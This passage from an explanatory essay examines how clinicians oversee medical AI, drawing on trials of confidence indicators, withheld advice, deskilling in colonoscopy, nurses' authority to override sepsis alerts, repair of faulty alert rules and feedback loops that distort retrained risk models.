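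Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. GPT-5.1 was itself one of the three rating models, and it may not flag a mistake that it makes naturally. If the other two models also miss the mistake, the light turns green on a wrong recommendation, which could make a physician more likely to accept it. All three models would also have approved the lisinopril renewal, since none of them could see the missing prescription.

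A red light is also an alert, and its positive predictive value depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights will mark a wrong recommendation. In a clinic where 5% are wrong, only 30% will, and clinicians may start to ignore red lights as they ignore other alerts.

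### Withholding doubtful advice

If software can identify advice that is probably wrong, it could hide that advice and leave the decision to the clinician. Computer scientists call this form of escalation selective prediction. Developers usually estimate its benefit by simulation, assuming that clinicians who get no advice decide as they would have without any AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, using the same three causes of breathing failure as the heatmap trial. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the AI's ratings was likely to mislead. One group saw every rating. For the other group, the software replaced the misleading ratings with the message "the model defers to you" and showed the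 rest. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's rating was misleading.

| | No AI | Misleading rating shown | Misleading rating withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the ratings eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed ones. Clinicians who got no rating missed treatments about as often as those who got a wrong one, and more often than they had without AI. Missed treatment is probably the worse error, since a patient with untreated pneumonia may die. Part of the increase in missed treatments could come from the order of the cases, because clinicians always saw the three without AI first.

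Clinicians may have taken the missing rating to mean that the AI had found nothing, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The ratings that stayed on screen may also have drawn their attention. For example, if a patient had both pneumonia and heart failure, and the AI rated heart failure as likely but showed no rating for pneumonia, the clinician might treat only the heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation study in which withholding did reduce the harm from wrong advice, but people in that study saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. A hospital could do the same by hiding all three ratings whenever one is doubtful, but it would lose the good ratings too.

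Among clinicians who had never used decision-support software at work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher with AI than without it. Among those who had used such software, it was 2 points higher. Experience may teach people what a missing rating means. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare the two groups.

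These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which ratings to withhold, and included a few correct ones for realism. A real system would have to predict its own mistakes, and would still show some of them.

### AI that comments on the clinician's reasoning

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then produced a joint summary listing every diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then question the AI about any of it. The aim was for physicians to weigh two lines of reasoning instead of accepting or rejecting one answer.

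An earlier trial with the same cases and scoring gave physicians ordinary GPT-4 and found no significant improvement. Physicians without AI scored about the same in both trials, as did the AI alone, so Everett and colleagues credit the gain in their trial to the new way of working. That is plausible, but the two trials had different physicians and graders. The newer trial also had no group that saw the AI's answer without the summary, so it can't show how much the commentary added. Of the 43 physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, 14 never discussed the case with the AI, but all 14 changed some answers after reading its output.

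Whether physicians saw the AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers made no significant difference to the overall score. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. The AI did well alone and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial mainly measured how well physicians took up good advice. It can't show how the summary would affect a physician given bad advice.

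The AI tends to repeat the diagnosis of a physician who answers first, which also makes its commentary less useful as a check. A developer could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

### AI that checks in the background

The clinician can also do the whole task while software checks the result and gives an alert only if it finds a problem. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study, participants worried about AI that would demand constant vigilance, for example if every area it highlighted on an X-ray had to be cross-checked. They preferred AI that checked clinicians' own readings of scans, and one wanted "just a hand to help spot the errors".

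Having clinicians finish their own reading before they see the AI's output limits the harm when the AI misses something. The screening readers who missed cancers had the AI's prompts on screen while they looked at the mammograms. A reader who finishes before any prompt appears can't be reassured by the lack of one, so if the AI also misses the cancer, the patient is no worse off than if it hadn't been used. This protection weakens if clinicians read less carefully because they expect the AI to catch their mistakes.

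The main test with real patients is the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, whose result was consistent with a modest benefit or none. False alarms probably don't explain this result, because the officers often failed to follow alerts that the panel of physicians judged sound.

How much the software reduces errors depends on how clinicians respond to its alerts. Suppose clinicians make 150 wrong decisions in 1,000, and the software flags 120 of them along with 34 correct decisions. If clinicians reverse every flagged decision, errors fall from 150 to 64. If they reverse a random half of the flagged decisions, errors fall only to 107. They could get below 64 by recognising some of the 34 false alarms, which requires reading the alerts.

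AI can also make suggestions earlier, while the clinician is still talking to the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested spoken suggestions at this stage and found a sign of overreliance. The clinician has not yet made a decision for the software to check, so the suggestions can anchor the clinician's judgment, as any first opinion can.

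### Training in AI use

Of the remedies, training has the least direct evidence. Every physician in both Pakistani trials had taken a course, so neither trial measured the course's effect. The traffic-light trial does show that changing the screen can help people who are already trained.

The experiment with the imaginary drug showed that clinicians may not learn a system's faults just by using it. A course could teach them these faults by having them judge cases unaided, then showing them the AI's answers and then the correct ones.

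A trial of such a course would need an untrained comparison group, and both correct and incorrect AI advice, to show whether training helps clinicians tell good advice from bad or only makes them more suspicious of all advice.

### Errors and time compared

The trials used different tasks and different measures of success, so their results can't be ranked by size.

| Design | Effect on errors | Cost in time |
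|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Did not help participants reject a failing AI's advice, and physicians took up less good advice on diagnosis and next steps | About one to one and a half minutes more per case |
| Heatmaps | No clear reduction in harm from a biased model | One more image to interpret |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Wrong advice followed much less than with a ranked list, but no less than with a bare diagnosis | About 125 more words to read than with a bare diagnosis |
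| Traffic light and accuracy figure | Higher average score across right and wrong advice | Little extra to read |
| Withholding advice | Fewer unneeded treatments than with wrong advice, but no fewer missed ones | About one minute more over nine cases |
| Joint summary with commentary | Higher scores than with ordinary reference sources, with no test on planted errors | More than ten minutes per case in total |
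| Background checking | Possibly fewer treatment failures | The clinician's usual work, plus time to read alerts |

In a study by Everett and colleagues, physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 631 seconds when they saw the analysis first. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

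The traffic light has the best result so far for helping doctors catch more of an AI's errors, and it takes little time. It still needs a test on errors that the AI makes naturally, at the rate they normally occur. Background checking suits a practice that wants to catch its doctors' errors, but it saves no labour, because a doctor still has to decide every renewal. The joint summary suits a difficult diagnosis but would be slow for renewals, since ninety at ten and a half minutes each would take nearly 16 hours.

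## What supervisors need: time, skill and authority

A doctor could check ninety renewals thoroughly in sixteen hours, but may have only three. The doctor may also not have decided a renewal unaided for months, and may need permission to refuse one. Whether reviewers can meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight therefore depends heavily on how much time, training and authority the hospital gives them.

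### Why checking can take as long as deciding

A doctor deciding on a prescription renewal unaided checks the chart for reasons to refuse before reaching an answer, whereas a reviewer starts with the software's answer and has to check whether the facts support it. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist only has to look at the spot. But Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis several paragraphs long may take much the same reasoning as making one independently.

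Software can save time on simpler tasks. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 105,000 women, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI. The evidence for written advice and drafts is much weaker.

Written advice can also leave something out, with nothing on the screen to show the reviewer where to look. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give the example of software that recommends sending a patient home for physiotherapy. The patient can barely walk and lives up several flights of stairs, which the record doesn't mention. A clinician who can't see what data the recommendation used has to ask about everything. Janhonen and colleagues argue that if nobody could assess the software's reasons in a reasonable clinical time, the software is making the decision, even if its supplier calls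 it decision support.

Clinicians who review notes instead of writing them may also know less about their patients. AHRQ points to the "generation effect", the finding that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. A doctor who approves notes written by software may remember less at the next visit, and so be less likely to notice a mistake in the next draft.

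### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors have little time to check AI-drafted replies to patients. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, an average of 36 seconds each. Many messages need only a glance, but reading a 120-word draft takes about half a minute, not counting the time to open the patient's chart.

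Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation to see whether physicians would catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics each handled 18 messages and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

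So in roughly another quarter of cases, the physician changed something but left the error in. A clinic that treats every edited draft as properly reviewed would overestimate how many errors its doctors catch. Asking the physicians wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since 90% of them called the drafts trustworthy. However, the simulation had no comparison group of physicians writing replies from scratch, who also make mistakes, so it can't show that drafts make replies worse.

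AI-drafted replies to patients probably don't save doctors much time unless the doctors read them less carefully. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who studied 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors concluded that editing an AI's reply may take longer than writing one.

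### How many cases one reviewer can check

Suppose a doctor takes three minutes to decide a renewal unaided and two minutes to review the AI's recommendation. In three hours a day, the doctor can decide 60 renewals unaided or review 90, so the software raises capacity by half if the doctor overrides nothing. Overrides reduce that gain because each takes at least as long as an unaided decision. Opening the request and the chart and signing take 45 seconds of each two-minute review, which leaves 75 seconds to look for a problem.

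The practice then takes over a neighbouring clinic, and the volume doubles to 180 renewals a day.

| What the practice does | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Gives the doctor six hours | Three hours a day that the doctor would have spent with patients |
| Keeps to three hours and two minutes per case | 90 more unread requests every day, or 450 after a five-day week |
| Keeps to three hours and one minute per case | 15 seconds to look for a problem instead of 75 |
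| Reviews 90 and sends out the rest unchecked | No prior review for half of the patients |

When the volume doubles, halving the time per case is the easiest option to adopt by default, because nobody has to authorise it and the log still shows a signature on every renewal. Suppose this cuts the time for checking each recommendation from 75 seconds to 15. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the doctor catches 40% of those in 75 seconds, 2.7 errors a day get through before the volume doubles. If the share caught falls in proportion to the checking time, it drops to 8%, and 8.3 errors a day reach patients, about three times as many as before. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since a good reviewer looks first where errors are most likely. But the doctor would have to catch the same share of errors in 15 seconds as in 75 for the number getting through to only double.

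Review can also take staff away from patients who need them more. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which pulls them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors the tools rigorously and leaves decisions to its care teams.

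When hospitals count the time an AI tool saves, they can easily leave out the time staff spend checking it. Mount Sinai in New York uses an AI agent to phone patients before a heart procedure, and the head of the unit credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse at the hospital testified that nurses still have to check the agent's work. The hospital would have to subtract the time spent on those checks to know how much time it has gained.

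### Deskilling and the Polish colonoscopy study

Time helps only a reviewer who still knows how to do the task. Clinicians who regularly use AI can lose the ability to work without it, which is called deskilling. Trainees who use the software from the start may never acquire that ability, which some researchers call never-skilling. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey of US health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

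The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

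Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors had it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The uncertainty range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

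The study was observational, so the fall could have had other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The centres may also have seen different patients in the two periods, although the fall persisted after statistical adjustment.

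Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for the software's marker might search less actively on a day without it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study. Doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the abilities it needs when the software is absent or wrong.

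In Poland, doctors found fewer adenomas in the 648 patients they examined without the software. Those patients were no better off if the cause was habit rather than lost skill. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy, because a reminder to search actively might correct a habit, while a lost skill needs practice.

Budzyń and colleagues note that this effect, if real, could also make AI look better than it is in the trials that favour it. Doctors in these trials often perform colonoscopies both with and without the software, so if using it makes them worse at working without it, the comparison group's results will be worse.

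### The 2026 study from Norway

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The table shows how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. These polyps include most adenomas large enough to matter, but also other growths.

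| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly from beginning to end. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the uncertainty range for the change in odds was from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely among them.

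But the Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in Poland may fade once the software has gone. Doctors at a hospital whose software occasionally breaks down are in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they have no time to readjust. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

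The Norwegian results provide little evidence about beginners, because even the less experienced group had done at least 100 colonoscopies. These doctors found more polyps with AI, but their unaided work showed no clear lasting improvement. They were also gaining experience over nearly two years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Better evidence that AI can keep people from learning comes from outside medicine. In a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learnt. Lenharo reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. The trial shows that someone can complete a task with AI without learning to check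 the result, though a quiz after one short task can't show what happens over years of medical training.

### Taking over when the software stops

A clinician has to take over when the system fails, when the hospital suspends it, or when it escalates a case. The more reliable the system is, the less practice the clinician gets at deciding unaided. A doctor who handles 1,000 renewals a year with software that works 99% of the time decides ten of them unaided, compared with 100 if the software worked 90% of the time.

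Those ten probably come together, during an outage that also affects every other doctor in the practice. If an unaided decision takes three minutes instead of two, the practice can handle a third fewer renewals that day, even if nobody's skill has faded. Escalation causes a different problem, because the system handles the easy cases and passes on the hard ones, so a doctor who has decided few easy cases recently has to start with the hardest.

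Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, described how staff already react: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth in Ohio, is more hopeful. Chehade once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

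Chehade's comparison with keyhole surgery supports letting a skill lapse once something else can replace it. Keyhole surgeons gained other ways to deal with complications, but even then patients depended for years on surgeons who could still perform open surgery. A practice whose only backup for its renewal software is a doctor still needs that doctor's unaided skill.

### Keeping unaided skill

Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Most remedies are still proposals. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a letter published alongside theirs, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov call for AI-off sessions and structured competence checks for trainees. Some health systems control which AI tools trainees use. Dyrda (2026) reports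 in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, a US hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees.

Sessions without AI may harm patients. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. On those figures, doctors would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients per 100 colonoscopies with the AI switched off. Many studies of everyday practice have found no such benefit, and if that is the case, switching the AI off would have little effect on patients. A hospital could avoid the problem by having doctors practise on recorded colonoscopies with known findings.

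Checking an individual doctor's competence takes more cases than most hospitals have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, a hospital would need more than 800 of the doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and as many from after. None of the Norwegian doctors did half that number in any phase. A hospital therefore needs a test with known answers to tell whether one doctor is getting worse, though it can pool its doctors' results to check the department as a whole.

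Hospitals also rehearse for computer failures with downtime drills, in which staff work for a few hours as if a system had stopped. A drill can show how far staff fall behind and whether they know whom to call and where the paper forms are. It can also show whether they would still notice a dangerous drug combination, but only if the practice cases include one.

### Permission to override

A reviewer who finds an error also needs the authority to act on it. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis. Hospital protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, a sign of failing kidneys, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told Hart to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who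 overheard them ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's account, as told to Scientific American. The hospital wouldn't discuss the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it. The software had only reported a risk, but the protocol turned that report into an order, and Hart had to disobey a senior colleague to override it.

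Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it didn't account for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert, and Beebe needed a physician's approval to deviate from it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because people with leukaemia are prone to serious infections and a nurse who wrongly dismisses an alert could delay life-saving treatment. Requiring approval prevents some wrong overrides, but it also prevents some correct ones, particularly at night, when a physician may take longer to answer. A hospital could reduce this problem by letting the nurse pause the treatment for a short, fixed time while calling a physician.

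Punishing overrides that turn out to be wrong is harder to defend. If a nurse's overrides are right 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the next ten will be wrong. Almost every nurse who used independent judgement would eventually face discipline, so nurses could best protect themselves by following the alerts. A fairer test is whether the override was reasonable given what the nurse knew at the time.

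Stopping a system altogether usually requires someone with higher authority. UC Davis Health also tried BioButton, a chest sensor that sent alerts about changes in patients' vital signs. Beebe, who represented the nurses' union, had asked for a formal discussion before it arrived, and says the alerts were too vague to act on. The hospital ended the pilot after about a year because it found no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Taking a year to stop a device may be acceptable if it mainly wastes nurses' time, but when a system is recommending dangerous doses, a hospital needs someone on duty at all hours who can suspend it, and enough staff to do its work by hand until it returns.

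### Why accepting is easier

Even a clinician with full authority to override an AI may have reasons not to. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist, told the Science Media Centre that an expert who might have to defend overruling an AI could see agreeing with it as less risky. If a patient comes to harm after a doctor overrides a recommendation, the mistake is the doctor's alone, whereas a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation has made the same mistake as the software.

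Paperwork and targets add to the pressure. Suppose a doctor can accept a renewal with a signature but must fill in a three-minute form to override it. At two minutes per case, each override puts the doctor one and a half cases behind. A careful doctor will look slow to a manager who counts renewals per hour, while the errors a faster doctor misses may go unnoticed for months. Janhonen and colleagues argue that such productivity pressures lead clinicians to adopt recommendations with little or no assessment of their own.

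These pressures discourage both good and bad overrides, so they could help when a reviewer overturns too many sound recommendations. But they are strongest when the doctor is busiest, whether or not the advice is sound.

A practice could ask doctors for their reasons when they accept AI advice as well as when they reject it. Sánchez supports a recommendation that clinicians should be able to justify either decision on grounds other than the fact that the software gave the advice, and should record those grounds. If the doctor accepts 85 of the day's 90 renewals, spending half a minute explaining each acceptance would take about 43 minutes of the three hours. The practice could instead ask about one acceptance in ten, chosen at random after the doctor has signed but before the order goes out, which would take about four minutes.

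Doctors can come to write reasons as automatically as they sign their names. "Will monitor" is already the most common reason given for dismissing a medication alert, and "reviewed chart" could easily become the most common reason for accepting a renewal. The practice could check some of these reasons against the record's access log, which shows whether the doctor opened the potassium result.

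## How clinicians' corrections change the system

A doctor who refuses the lisinopril renewal protects only that patient. The software will recommend the same renewal for the next patient with a cardiologist at another hospital, unless someone uses the override to change the software. They can do this in four main ways.

| Route | Who decides | Typical time | In the renewal case |
|---|---|---|---|
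| The hospital or practice edits a rule or threshold | The team that maintains its alerts, or a committee | Days to months | The software holds renewals for patients who see outside specialists |
| The vendor retrains the model | The vendor, within regulators' limits | Months to years | A new version treats heart patients' renewals as riskier |
| A learning system uses the override as training data | The vendor's engineers, who set the schedule and the rules | Weeks to months | The software recommends fewer renewals for similar patients |
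| Someone reports harm or a near miss | The hospital for its own patients, the vendor or regulator for everyone | Hours to more than a year | The practice switches the software off until someone fixes the gap |

It takes many overrides to change the system through retraining, because one override among thousands of renewals barely affects the retrained model. A single clear report, however, could lead a practice to connect its records to the other hospital's.

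### What an override can mean

An override shows that the clinician departed from the software's recommendation, but not why. A log would record all four of these refusals the same way.

| Why the doctor refused the renewal | Was the advice wrong? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Another hospital has added spironolactone | Yes, because the record was incomplete | Importing outside prescriptions |
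| The patient has a potassium test booked for tomorrow | No, but it came a day early | Waiting for the result |
| A colleague renewed the drug this morning | No, but someone had already acted on it | Updating the medication list faster |
| The drug gives this patient a cough | Yes for this patient, though not for most | Recording the side effect |

Clinicians' stated reasons for overriding an alert often show that they are delaying action rather than disagreeing with the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, none of which means that the alert was wrong.

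Many logs don't record a useful reason for an override. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that 38% of more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals had no recorded reason. Another 43% had the reason "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision. Staff typed their own explanation for fewer than one in 200 overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

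Acceptances are as hard to interpret as overrides, because a doctor who signs a renewal may have checked it carefully or not at all. Both can therefore put wrong labels in training data. The reviewer described earlier corrected 20 errors but also overturned 38 correct recommendations, so if a vendor treated every override as a correction, about two-thirds of those labels would be wrong. The 30 errors the reviewer missed would be labelled as good advice.

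### Repairing alerts from clinicians' comments

People can resolve much of this ambiguity by reading clinicians' comments and checking them against the chart. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher noticed by chance that doctors were disputing alerts in the box for override reasons. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then examined the 120 alert rules that had received at least ten comments. They compared up to 50 comments per rule with the patient's chart and the rule's logic. They found that 62 rules were broken and 13 could be improved. Together these made up 27% of all the rules that had produced an alert in the study period.

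One of the broken rules warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. Doctors complained that the alert fired for patients whose potassium was normal. The rule was misfiring whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the hospital corrected the logic, the alert fired 474 times a week, down from 977. Another rule recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, because it didn't classify carvedilol as a beta blocker. A third prompted doctors to order blood tests for patients using cyclosporine eye drops, which don't require them. Correcting this third rule did not significantly change how often it fired.

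The figure of 62 comes from a strict standard, since a rule counted as broken if it misfired even once in the sample. Some of those rules may have worked well most of the time.

Ranking rules by how often they received a comment identified faulty ones no better than chance. But ranking them by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, compared with the 12 or 13 that a random selection would contain. The organisation now sends the team that maintains its alerts a daily email with all comments from the previous 24 hours.

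Clinicians can't report a missing alert in an override comment, because there is no alert to override. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found this kind of failure particularly hard to detect. Common causes included software upgrades, changed codes and staff accidentally disabling a rule. Malfunctions often went unnoticed for a long time.

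Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) in Tennessee ran Clickbusters, a competition with prizes for repairing alerts, which McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*. Each volunteer reviewed an alert's logic, firing data and history, the clinical evidence behind it, and cases in which users had rejected it. They also discussed possible changes with the people affected and tested the new version before release. According to VUMC (2022), the programme's sponsors, not the volunteers, decided on each change or passed it to a clinical governance committee.

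In two three-month rounds, the volunteers reviewed 84 of the hospital's alerts, and weekly firings fell by 15%, or more than 70,000. The drop was large, but only about 9% of the original firings had interrupted anyone, and the number of firings doesn't measure patient safety.

Some alerts stay in use even when nearly everyone overrides them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. An expert panel reviewed the eight with stable firing rates and attributed four of them to regulatory requirements. Nurses overrode one such alert, about planning a patient's discharge, 86% of the time. The hospital can redesign an alert like that but may not be free to remove it.

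Three other alerts had risen sharply. One of them warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. A technical group found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. But the hospital had just ended its universal masking policy for COVID-19. An override log would have shown only that a once tolerable alert had become a nuisance.

### How a successful warning spoils its own training data

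A hospital can read and correct a rule about potassium, but a model that estimates risk from hundreds of measurements has no single line to correct, so the vendor usually retrains it on newer records. Those records describe patients whose care the model has already influenced. If the model's warnings led staff to treat patients who would otherwise have become seriously ill, the records show patients with warning signs who did well. This effect is called outcome contamination, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls the cycle of influencing care and retraining on the results an outcome feedback loop.

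Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive on a hospital's wards with fast breathing and falling blood pressure. Without a warning, 300 of them would deteriorate. The hospital installs a model that sends an alert when the predicted risk is 15% or more. Staff respond to every alert, and early treatment prevents two-thirds of the deteriorations. Each year, the vendor retrains the model only on the previous year's records.

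| Year | Alert for these signs? | Patients who deteriorate | Risk in a model trained on that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | No | 300 | 30% |
| First | Yes | 100 | 10% |
| Second | No | 300 | 30% |
| Third | Yes | 100 | 10% |

In the first year, only 10% of the patients with warning signs deteriorate. The signs are as dangerous as before, but the records no longer show this, so the retrained model puts these patients' risk below the threshold and sends no alert. In the second year, 200 more patients deteriorate than in the first.

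The problem gets worse when staff act on alerts more consistently. If they had ignored half of the alerts at random, 200 patients would have deteriorated in the first year, and the retrained model would have estimated the risk at 20%. The system would have kept issuing the alert because staff had left so many patients untreated.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses the term "naive model replacement" for retraining that ignores the effect of the earlier model. Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated how much damage this could do by running simulations with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, which means more false alarms.

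A model can also contaminate the data for a different model. In another of the simulations, a hospital first used a model that predicted kidney injury and then developed one that predicted death. The second model had 8% to 15% lower specificity as a result. A vendor may therefore need to know what other software a hospital was using when it collected the records. The simulations relied on assumptions about how well clinicians' responses worked, so they show that this damage can happen but not how often it does.

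Retraining can help when nobody has acted on the predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* used six years of past records to test a model that predicted which emergency patients would be admitted. Retraining the model every six months raised its average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave no further benefit. The original model performed worst from 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic changed who came to hospital. A vendor that never retrains its model avoids contamination but cannot adapt the model to changes like this.

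### Protecting the training data

The simplest precaution is to keep the old records. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites research in which models retrained on the full history withstood feedback loops better than models updated on recent data alone. In the ward example, one year of records from before the model and one year from after it give an average risk of 20%, so the alert continues. But the old records count for less with each new year, and after four years with the alert, the average falls to 14% and the alert stops.

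Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected. A vendor could then leave treated patients out of the training data, but this creates a different error. Suppose staff treat the 600 patients who look sickest, 40% of whom would otherwise have deteriorated, and leave the other 400, whose risk is 15%. A model trained only on the untreated patients would estimate the risk at 15%, half the 30% that the whole group would face without treatment. Statistical methods can adjust for recorded differences between the groups, but not for a nurse's unrecorded impression that someone looked unwell.

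AI-written notes raise a related problem, because a later model may learn from them as if clinicians had written them. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes marking records that AI has influenced and pausing retraining when too many are marked. It acknowledges that the limit would be hard to set, that clinicians might see the marking as surveillance, and that no hospital system is known to do this.

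A held-out group gives cleaner evidence. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose that a subset of patients receive care that the risk score doesn't guide. The vendor then retrains the model on their data. If the hospital withheld the alert for a random 100 of the 1,000 patients, about 30 would deteriorate, instead of 10 with the alert. The estimated risk would be 30%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 21% to 39%, well above the threshold.

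Those 20 extra deteriorations are serious, although losing the alert for a year would cause 200. A larger group makes the new model more accurate but leaves more patients without the alert. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that, with a well-chosen group size, the total harm grows more slowly than the population, so a population eight times as large has about four times the harm.

One objection is that the hospital would be withholding a warning it believes is useful. This objection is strong if trials have already shown that the warning helps patients. If they haven't, the held-out group would also serve as a trial, because the hospital could compare the 30% with the 10%.

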